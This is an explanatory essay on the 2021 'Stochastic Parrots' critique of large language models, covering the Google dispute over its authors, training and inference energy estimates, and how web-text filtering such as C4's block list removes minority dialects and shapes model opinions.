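# The "Stochastic Parrots" Critique of Language Models: Bias, Kinds of Harm and Evidence from Systems in Use

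## The 2021 paper and the ideas it built on

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models, the software behind today's chatbots. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led a Google team studying the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that these models pick up prejudices from the web text they learn from and produce fluent text that nobody is accountable for, and that the harm falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged.

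The paper owes much of its fame to Google's parting with both Gebru and Mitchell in the months before it appeared, and to its title, which became a catchphrase in a much wider debate over whether AI understands anything. Its evidence comes from the models of 2018 to 2020. Whether its argument also applies to the systems that employers, hospitals and care services have since adopted is a separate question, and the answer depends on distinctions that few people needed in 2020.

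### Language models, from training to use

A language model is a system that learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Given the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that", a model might assign a probability of 0.62 to "she" as the next word, 0.17 to "he", 0.12 to "the" and the remaining 0.09 to the rest of its vocabulary (these numbers are invented). To write, the software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This random choice makes the process "stochastic", which means governed by chance.

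The model's probabilities come from training, in which software takes a real passage, hides the next word, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the true word slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true word. The error is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48, if the passage continues with "she", and −ln 0.17, or about 1.77, if it continues with "he". Over billions of passages, the average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. So if nurses in the collected text are women nine times out of ten, training rewards the model for reproducing that ratio.

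This first round of training, usually on a large share of the public web, produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since the web is full of lists of questions. Developers then use sample answers and ratings of the model's output to teach it to follow instructions, prefer some answers and refuse to give others. This later training is called post-training.

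People deal with deployed systems, which include more than a base model. An employer's screening tool, for example, might consist of a post-trained model, an instruction to score each application from 1 to 10, a cut-off below which nobody reads the application, and a recruiter who reads the rest. Bias can enter, grow or shrink at any of these points, so a finding about a base model does not show how biased the screening tool is.

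### What existed in 2020

Bender and Gebru began work on the paper in September 2020. Two years earlier, Google had published BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Its larger version had 340 million parameters. By October 2019 Google was using BERT to interpret long search queries, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. The other two models that mattered most were OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predicted the next word. GPT-2 (2019) learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3, announced in mid-2020, had 175 billion parameters, was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, and could sustain a plausible style for paragraphs at a time.

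Few people outside the field had read much of this output. For decades engineers had used language models mainly as components of other systems, such as speech recognisers and translation programs, where they helped choose among candidate sentences. BERT, too, was typically used to classify text and find answers in it. Some machine-written prose did reach the public. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) mentions a college student whose AI-generated self-help blog went viral, and somebody used a GPT-3 program to post on Reddit. ChatGPT was two years away. The paper's warnings about synthetic text were therefore largely forecasts, while its claims about bias inside the models rested on experiments that other researchers had already run.

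Researchers had earlier run similar experiments on word embeddings, which were commonly used to represent words before BERT. A word embedding is a fixed list of a few hundred numbers, computed from the words that appear near a given word. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists, and the differences between lists also carry information. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this arithmetic to embeddings made from Google News articles. When they calculated which word stands to "woman" as "computer programmer" stands to "man", the result was "homemaker". The source text was journalism, so the problem was not limited to the more offensive parts of the web.

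Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan followed in 2017 with a measurement adapted from psychology. The Implicit Association Test times how quickly people pair, say, first names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Caliskan and her colleagues replaced reaction time with the angle between embeddings. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words *A* and *B*, they computed

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

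and then compared the scores of two groups of words. In embeddings trained on web text, European American names lay closer to pleasant words than African American names did, and women's names lay closer to words about family, men's to words about careers. The method also recovered the harmless preference for flowers over insects, and its gender scores for occupations tracked the real share of women in those jobs. One learning procedure had picked up a commonplace, a labour statistic and a racial prejudice, and nothing in the geometry marks which is which. Neither study, however, looked at a decision that anybody had made with such embeddings.

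### What the paper argues

According to Simonite, Gebru and Mitchell had learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without anyone from their team. That same month, in a private exchange on Twitter, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of the technology. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. The published version lists four authors, with Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The acknowledgments explain that an employer had required some of the seven contributors to remove their names. Slides by Bender (2022) name the three contributors not listed as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The paper makes its argument through a survey of 158 references and contains no new experiments.

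"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks how big a language model is too big, and whether developers have thought enough about the risks. It makes four arguments. First, large models take a great deal of money and energy, and the communities that climate change hits first are the least likely to benefit from them. Second, the web text used to train the models overrepresents the outlook of groups with social power, and developers gather so much of it that nobody can document what it contains. Third, researchers focus on beating tests of language understanding with systems that, the paper argues, handle only the form of language, which takes effort away from smaller and better-documented approaches. Fourth, readers take fluent text for something that somebody meant, so they may act on output that repeats the biases of its training data and has no accountable author. The resulting harms range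 from stereotyping to wrongful arrest. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in its view, the model joins word sequences by probability without reference to meaning.

These arguments don't all depend on the same claims. The argument about cost and most of the argument about data would hold even if language models were proven to understand every word. The argument about harm from synthetic text depends on biased output and a reader who trusts it. Bender and colleagues describe one exception that needs no such reader, in which a model is used out of sight in a system that classifies text, and its bias affects the people the system sorts. This case, which they cover in a short paragraph, is the closest the paper comes to discussing automated hiring or triage.

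"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before they start, and collect only as much data as they have the budget to document. They should hold "pre-mortems", meetings at which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes, and consult the people whom a system will affect, including those who never use it. Researchers should also look for ways to make progress without larger models. The authors acknowledge the objection that larger models might improve automatic captions, which can help deaf people, so avoiding them could hurt a group the authors want to protect. They reply that there are other ways to improve speech recognition and that, if larger models did prove necessary, developers could look for ways to limit the harms, such as a detectable watermark in synthetic text.

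The paper offers the least evidence about the steps between the base model and the user. The authors suggest in passing that further training on well-chosen text might keep a model up to date with changing language, and a footnote covers software that steers output towards a style or topic. They do not discuss training on human ratings of answers, which was still a research technique then and is now a routine part of post-training.

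### The dispute at Google

Google knew about the paper early. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. Vice reported that she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. The authors then sent it to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

In November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several team members, and set a deadline of 27 November. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, was allowed to read her a document of objections but not to send it. According to Gebru, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. Gebru wrote a six-page reply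 asking how she might revise the paper.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. The other email went to an internal list for women in Google's AI lab. Its full text, in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, shows that she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for the results. Kacholia rejected the terms the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because parts of the message to the list were inappropriate for a Google manager.

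Gebru says that Google fired her. "I hadn't resigned", she wrote in a tweet that ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reprinted; she had asked for "simple conditions first". Dean told staff that she had promised to leave if Google did not meet her demands and that the company accepted her decision to resign, a position Google still held in mid-2021. The two sides disagree more about what to call the events than about what happened. Both agree, as Fortune (2020) noted, that she left after the request to withdraw the paper. Gebru had named a condition for leaving but no date; Google chose the date and cited her email to the list as its reason for acting quickly.

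Platformer also printed Dean's objections to the paper. He wrote that the authors had given one day's notice where Google required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. He also wrote that they had ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Protesting employees disputed the two-week rule in a letter, citing data from internal reviews. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

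Dean's criticism of the paper's content was perhaps half right. MIT Technology Review, which obtained the draft, found that it did mention work on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias. But even the published version has little on technical methods for reducing bias. The remedy it proposes is better-chosen data. Authors usually fix such a gap by revising, and Bender said she was open to adding references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

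Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru and others believe that Google was suppressing criticism of a commercially promising technology. Some suspected a turf war with internal teams closer to the products. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Dean later said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity". The conference dropped Google as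 a sponsor.

### The phrase outruns the paper

Mitchell had expected people to find the paper boring, but the dispute gave it a far larger audience. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage in eight languages between 2020 and 2024, including a *New Yorker* piece titled "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" Days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society later made "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

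Apart from the title and one section heading, the phrase occurs only twice in the paper, once in its definition and once in the passage on captions. That passage discusses limiting the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition, which makes the phrase sound like a description of one use among several. In public, people mostly took it as a verdict on what the models are, to endorse or refute, and neglected the material on data, cost and accountability.

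The authors tried to bring that material back in March 2023 with a public event, *Stochastic Parrots Day*, at DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google. The announcement states that many of the harms they had warned of, "and more", had occurred. Its examples are the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content, whom the 2021 paper does not mention, and an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient. By October 2026 Salvaggio (2026) was calling the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy", and Bender and Mitchell had both published reconsiderations of it that year.

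## Model size, energy use and who bears the cost

Bender and colleagues discuss cost before anything else, because at the scale of the newest models they thought it should be "the first consideration". They argue as follows:

1. Larger language models take more energy and money to develop.
2. The benefits go mainly to people who speak a well-served language and can afford the products.
3. Climate damage reaches the world's most marginalised communities first.
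4. So the people who bear the cost are mostly not the people who benefit, which is unjust.

"Stochastic Parrots" asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is producing similar models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. The sea is likely to cover the Maldives by 2100, and floods in Sudan affected some 800,000 people in 2020. The paper describes the same divide within rich countries, between people who can buy a smart speaker that understands their accent and marginalised groups who suffer more than their share of environmental harm.

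The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral premise, that it is wrong to burden people for the sake of something that does little for them. Few people would deny this, but it counts against holiday flights as much as language models. The argument justifies singling out language models only if their emissions are large, growing fast or easy to avoid, which depends largely on the numbers.

### The 284-tonne estimate

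The best-known number in the argument comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several language systems for up to a day each, sampled the power the chips drew, and multiplied it by the developers' published training times. They then multiplied by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, and by 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the US average.

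Their most expensive item was a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of variants of a model to find a better design. Google researchers had run one to improve the Transformer, the design underlying BERT and GPT-3, and had reported a total of 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the "big" version of the Transformer on eight Nvidia P100 chips. That gave

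274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

or 284 tonnes of CO2. Bender and colleagues set this beside the 5 tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year. They call it the emissions of a "training procedure", which is easy to misread. By the same method, training the big Transformer once emitted 87 kilograms, over 3,000 times less. A laboratory runs a search once and can then reuse the design in many models.

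A month after the "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search as well as Jeff Dean, who had faulted Bender and colleagues for ignoring research on efficiency. They explained that the search had used a small stand-in for the big Transformer. The smaller model made each step 2.3 times cheaper, and each step processed an eighth as much text. With those two corrections, and Strubell's own assumptions about hardware, the estimate falls to 15 tonnes. Google had also used its own chips, which did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy, in a data centre with overheads of 10% instead of 58%. The actual search therefore came to

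6.8 days × 24 hours × 200 chips × 0.208 kW × 1.10 ≈ 7,500 kWh

or 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate.

Strubell and colleagues were wrong to miss the stand-in, but the mistake was understandable because, as Patterson and colleagues concede, the necessary details were scattered across several parts of the original paper. The remaining factor of about five arises because Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit in an average American data centre, and Google's was better than average.

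The correction is only a limited defence of large models, because Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 552 tonnes. They used performance figures from OpenAI and the average carbon intensity of the US grid. This emissions estimate is nearly twice the disputed figure, for one training run of the kind of model that worried Bender and colleagues. The example they used was badly wrong, but GPT-3 would have supported their argument better.

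The financial argument did not depend on the error. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search cost about $150,000, for a gain of 0.1 points in BLEU, a score of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. They based that estimate on 32,623 hours of Google's chips, within ten hours of the figure that Patterson and colleagues later gave. They also added up the cost of one of their own projects, which took 4,789 training runs over six months. At cloud prices it would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, including less than $10,000 for electricity. Universities therefore run out of money for chips long before they struggle to pay for electricity, so Strubell and colleagues asked governments to fund shared computing centres. The gap between universities and the largest technology companies has since widened. Those companies' capital spending, much of it on data centres, passed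 $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026).

### Training, queries and the total

Patterson and colleagues write a model's carbon footprint as

(energy to train + number of queries × energy per query) × CO2 per unit of electricity

The parts of this formula have moved in opposite directions since 2021.

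Training the largest models now takes far more energy. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and others had forecast that emissions from training as a whole would eventually fall. They credited better designs, chips and data centres with a 65-fold cut in emissions in one example. Developers used such savings for larger training runs. In *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2026), the data scientist Hannah Ritchie cites a reported 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh) for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is about 240 times the figure for GPT-3. At the carbon intensity Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3, this would mean roughly 130,000 tonnes of CO2, though the true amount depends on where the electricity came from.

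Answering a question, by contrast, takes very little energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025), a study by Google researchers of the company's own machines, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle reserve machines, and cooling and other overheads. The figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining the method, and a Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh.

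Google's energy figure leaves out training. It is also a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. Their emissions figure, 0.03 grams of CO2 per prompt, is lower because it takes into account the clean power Google buys. Without that adjustment, the part of the figure that comes from electricity would be about 0.08 grams instead of 0.02.

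Total electricity use is still growing quickly. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption by centres that focus on AI rose by 50% in 2025. Ritchie puts their use at 155 TWh, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and calculates that chatbot questions can explain only a small part of it. Even 10 billion questions a day, four times the number reported for ChatGPT, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the AI-focused centres' use. At an energy forum in June 2026, the IEA's Natalie Kauf (2026) similarly said in *Key questions on energy and AI* that the electricity data centres now use could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

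Companies don't publish what the other 98% is for. Some of it goes to training. At 0.3 Wh per query, the energy reported for training Grok 4 would be enough to answer about a trillion questions, more than a year of ChatGPT's traffic. But the IEA's 2026 report, as quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*, found that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference" (running a finished model). Heavier uses probably account for much of the energy spent on inference. Making a video, or having an agent carry out a multi-step task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Ritchie estimates that someone who gives an agent 24 long tasks a day, at 100 Wh each, adds about 7% to an average American's electricity use. The 98% may also include summaries in search results, advertising and the ranking of social media posts, though some of those systems are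 not language models.

Bender and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that a deployed model might use far more energy in operation than in training, so a model that takes more energy to train but less to run could be the better choice. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, training takes 10% of the energy and answering queries takes 90%. A model that needs twice the training energy but 20% less per query would then reduce total energy use by 8%. Whether an energy-intensive training run is worthwhile therefore depends on how many people use the model and for what.

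### Who pays and who benefits

The effect on the Maldives depends only on total emissions. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double, to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be some 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector, and as much as 70 million people emit at Bender's figure of 5 tonnes each. The total includes film streaming and online banking as well as AI. On these figures, language models contribute modestly to climate change, but their contribution is growing fast enough to raise a real question of fairness. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe does the Maldives no measurable harm. The decisions that matter are made by companies, which choose what models to build and whether to put them into products where people use them without choosing to.

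Other costs fall on people who live near data centres. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie, and Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city. Whether nearby residents' electricity bills rise depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for upgrades. These residents live in rich countries, so the burden doesn't fall only on poor people far away.

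The claim about benefits is harder to judge. The smart speaker is now a dated example, since anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, often for free. The part of the claim about language is stronger. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers, have little or no support from language technology. They also note that only 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English.

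Large models can nevertheless narrow the gap, because what a model learns from one language carries over to others. Bender and colleagues themselves mention a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. Its performance varied by language, but in four languages with little available text, it did better at tasks such as labelling parts of speech than models trained on a comparable amount of text in each language alone. Patterson and colleagues describe a bigger effect in GShard, a Google system with 600 billion parameters that translated 100 languages into English. As the model grew, translation quality rose for every language, but most for those with the least text, so Yoruba gained more than Spanish. If that holds generally, refusing to build larger models would also disadvantage speakers of neglected languages.

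But a large gain from a low starting point can still leave a poor translation, and translation into English helps English readers at least as much as Yoruba speakers. Bender and colleagues also cite the Masakhane project as another route, since its participants develop translation for African languages without amassing terabytes of text. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and concerns translation and grammatical labelling. A current assistant does much more, and a fair test would ask it the same questions in English and in Dhivehi and compare the errors. The older results support the claim that languages get unequal service, but not the further idea that scale makes the inequality worse.

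### Whether size is the problem

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, published six weeks before the conference, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2021) agreed with most of the paper but objected to its focus on model size. The question in its title is whether language models can be too big, and in his view "Size has nothing to do with it". A small model can also waste energy, learn from bad text and produce racist output. He feared that readers would conclude that small models were safe.

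On energy the figures from Patterson and colleagues bear him out, at least if size means the number of parameters:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share used for each piece of text | Training energy (MWh) | CO2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 | 0.25% | 24 | 4.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 0.1% | 179 | 72 |

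The number of parameters in a model is a poor general measure of the energy used to train it. GShard has over 200 times as many parameters as Meena, an early chatbot, but took about a tenth of the energy to train. GShard and the Switch Transformer are "sparse" models, which send each piece of text through only a small part of the network. A "dense" model uses every parameter each time, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Training therefore takes more energy when developers enlarge a dense model and change nothing else, as OpenAI more or less did between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

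According to Goldberg, Gebru replied on social media that model size includes the size of the training data and that the paper says so. The paper's opening sentence does measure size by both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that this still doesn't show that data can be too big. He wrote that the paper shows a large dataset may lack diversity or quality, which means that size is not enough, but not that size is bad. He argued that a large collection of good text might be better than a small one.

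That reply does not address what Bender and colleagues wrote about inspection. They argue that the larger a dataset is, the harder it is to know what it contains. Their warning about documentation debt, where a dataset is too large to document after it has been built, is also directly about size. DeNeutoy, a commenter on Goldberg's page, made a similar argument about models. If a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could search its workings exhaustively and would understand it far better. Large models also need several expensive chips just to run, which discourages outsiders from testing them for bias.

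Goldberg is right that small models need the same scrutiny, but his phrase "nothing to do with it" goes too far, because larger training sets are harder to read through. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 95 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 700 years to read them. BERT's 16 gigabytes would take the same reader 20 years, so training text becomes difficult to read through at sizes well below those that alarmed people in 2020.

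## How web text comes to overrepresent dominant views

Bender and colleagues argue that web text overrepresents the dominant viewpoint, that of groups with social power, because those groups have an advantage at every step from a person having something to say to a model learning from it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes three claims about dataset size without clearly separating them. It argues at length that a large dataset may still lack diversity. It also hints that a larger dataset may be less diverse, saying that new ways of framing an issue can get "lost in the big-ness of data". Finally, it warns that a dataset can be too large for anyone to know what it contains, and bases its main recommendation on this. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the second has the least.

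### From writer to training set

Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to have internet access, so they write more of the web. The mix of users also varies by site. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, and a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8% and 15% are women or girls.

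Some people join a platform and then leave. Bender and colleagues cite research that found several cases where Twitter suspended people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. The people who reported harassment included domestic abuse victims, immigrants, sex workers, and trans and disabled people. As they post less, the platform suits the remaining users better, which gives others more reason to leave.

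Next, a crawler has to find the text by following links from page to page. Older people in the United States and Britain have written at length about age discrimination on their own blogs, which some of them prefer to social media for sensitive subjects. Few other sites link to these blogs, so a crawler is less likely to find them.

Finally, developers filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. These pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training text, and pages linked from Reddit supplied another 22%, so the tastes of Reddit users influenced the selection twice. The classifier removed gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. For the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, Google researchers used a cruder filter, discarding every page that contained any of about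 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. Bender and colleagues predicted that this block list would also remove the writing of LGBTQ communities, where a word like "twink" is ordinary.

Modest losses at each stage can add up to a large one. Suppose that 1,000 people each have one page to write, and 200 of them belong to a minority. The percentages below are invented.

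| Stage | Share kept (majority / minority) | Majority pages | Minority pages | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Has internet access | 90% / 80% | 720 | 160 | 18.2% |
| Keeps posting | 90% / 75% | 648 | 120 | 15.6% |
| Crawler finds the page | 80% / 65% | 518 | 78 | 13.1% |
| Page passes the filter | 95% / 80% | 492 | 62 | 11.2% |

The minority starts with one page for every four from the majority and ends with about one for every eight. To get the final ratio, multiply the starting ratio by the relative survival rate at each stage:

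1/4 × (80/90) × (75/90) × (65/80) × (80/95) ≈ 0.13

No single stage cuts the ratio by as much as a fifth, so a developer who examined only one might see little to worry about.

If 10,000 people write instead of 1,000, the minority's share is still 11.2%, so size does not guarantee diversity. The share would fall as the dataset grows only if the survival rates got worse, perhaps because the developer replaced hand-picked sources with automatic filters. The rates could also improve, since a more thorough crawl might reach the older people's blogs. The larger dataset would also contain about 620 minority pages instead of 62, which may matter more than the share does to a model learning a dialect. Bender and colleagues do not show which of these effects is strongest.

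The paper's argument would be stronger if the example mentioned that the people who stay on a hostile platform are not a random sample of their group. They may be the ones whose opinions the majority finds easiest to accept. If so, counting authors would understate the loss of viewpoints.

Bender and colleagues give no survival rates of their own. Their figures describe the users of two websites. One is Reddit, whose users chose the links but mostly did not write the linked pages.

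### What the C4 filter removed

The filter is the easiest stage to test, because anyone who has the text can rerun it. In April 2021, Dodge, Sap and colleagues published *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit of C4, the dataset Google had used to train T5 and the Switch Transformer. Two of the eight authors had ties to the critique: Margaret Mitchell and William Agnew, whom Bender and colleagues credit with the observation about LGBTQ communities. But the team released the data so that others could check the results.

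Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built the same way but without the block list. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion words and punctuation marks, while C4 had 365 million pages and 156 billion words and punctuation marks. The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average about three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a longer page has more chances to include a listed word.

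To see whose English the list removed, they used a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four varieties of American English, and they assigned each page to the most likely one. Other researchers had trained the program on 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data on race.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the block list | Share of the pages left in C4 |
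|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Filtering removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. This strongly supports the claim that filters can silence minorities, and the effect is larger than a reader would expect from a list of mostly sexual terms.

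But the block list explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little African American English. About 256,000 pages in the dialect, or 0.07% of the corpus, remained after filtering. If these were 58% of the original number, the unfiltered version had about 440,000, or 0.11%. The share was already low before the block list was applied, for reasons the audit cannot separate. Many people who speak the dialect write standard English on web pages. C4's language detector also discarded any page it was less than 99% sure was English. And the program used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets, so it may fail to recognise it in longer texts.

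Dodge and colleagues also sorted a random 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be discarded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, though the sample is tiny.

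Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using block lists. But 31% of the 30 million discarded pages, or over 9 million, are largely sexual, and few developers would want to include them. The obvious replacement is a classifier that considers context, but classifiers also flag harmless text about marginalised groups. Bender and colleagues cite findings that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention such a group, so somebody would still need to check what a better filter removes.

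The audit also gives some support to the claim about access. Of 175,000 sampled pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States.

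### Whose opinions the models give

Bender and colleagues' boldest claim in this part of the paper is that, in American and British English, "white supremacist and misogynistic, ageist, etc. views are overrepresented" in training data compared with the general population. Figures about who writes online cannot establish this, because most young men on Reddit, for example, are not white supremacists. Showing an excess would require measuring how common the views are both in the text and among the public. The closest evidence in the paper is a count by other researchers, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. The count shows that such material was included, but not that it was more common there than in the general population.

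Opinion polls allow a more direct test, at least of the models' outputs. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares language models' answers to American poll questions, on topics from abortion to automation, with those of 60 demographic groups. In simplified form, if 70% of a group agree with a statement and the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.4, the gap is 30 percentage points, and a smaller average gap over many questions means the model fits the group better.

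The models' answers poorly matched those of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. This is what we would expect from the selection argument about older people online. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

Santurkar and colleagues also confirmed earlier observations that some models leaned to the left after training on human feedback, which suggests that a model's opinions don't come from its web text alone. Post-training involves far fewer people than the web does, and their preferences or instructions can move a model's answers away from those the web text would have produced. The poor fit with people over 65 could also come from this stage, if few of the raters are old.

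Whether the left lean counts against Bender and colleagues' claim depends on what "dominant" means. If the dominant viewpoint is the racism and misogyny they name, a left-leaning model does not express it. If it is the outlook of well-educated people with influence over technology companies, the lean may be an example of it. Bender and colleagues do not specify which they mean, and their claim cannot be tested if any lean would confirm it. A fair test would specify in advance whose views count as dominant.

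The models in that study are several generations old, and developers can change a model's opinions each time they repeat post-training. The results are therefore a poor guide to how any current assistant leans. What they do establish is that a study of the training text alone cannot answer the question. (Whether a model ought to mirror public opinion in the first place is a separate matter.)

### Value lock

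Even a perfectly representative collection of text goes out of date. Bender and colleagues use the term "value lock" for the risk that technology built on text from one period will keep spreading that period's attitudes after people have abandoned them.

Bender and colleagues use Black Lives Matter to show how older training text can miss a change in how people understand events. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and wrote the articles sooner. They also created and updated articles about earlier shootings and cases of police brutality. The facts of those cases had not changed, but people had come to see them as connected. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have learned about them as isolated events, if at all. Newer text is not always fairer, though. Bender and colleagues add that a movement the press ignores may never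 reach the training data, and that news outlets tend to cover violence and pass over peaceful protest.

Bender and colleagues' argument also rested on a forecast that the cost of computing alone would probably stop even large companies from fully retraining their models often enough to keep up. That now looks too pessimistic. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally of models that fall under a European disclosure rule, lists seven versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to which the rule has applied since August 2025. A new version number does not prove that the developer trained a new base model, since it may have repeated only the post-training, which is cheaper. But even that would be close to a possible remedy Bender and colleagues suggested, provided that somebody chose the new text with care.

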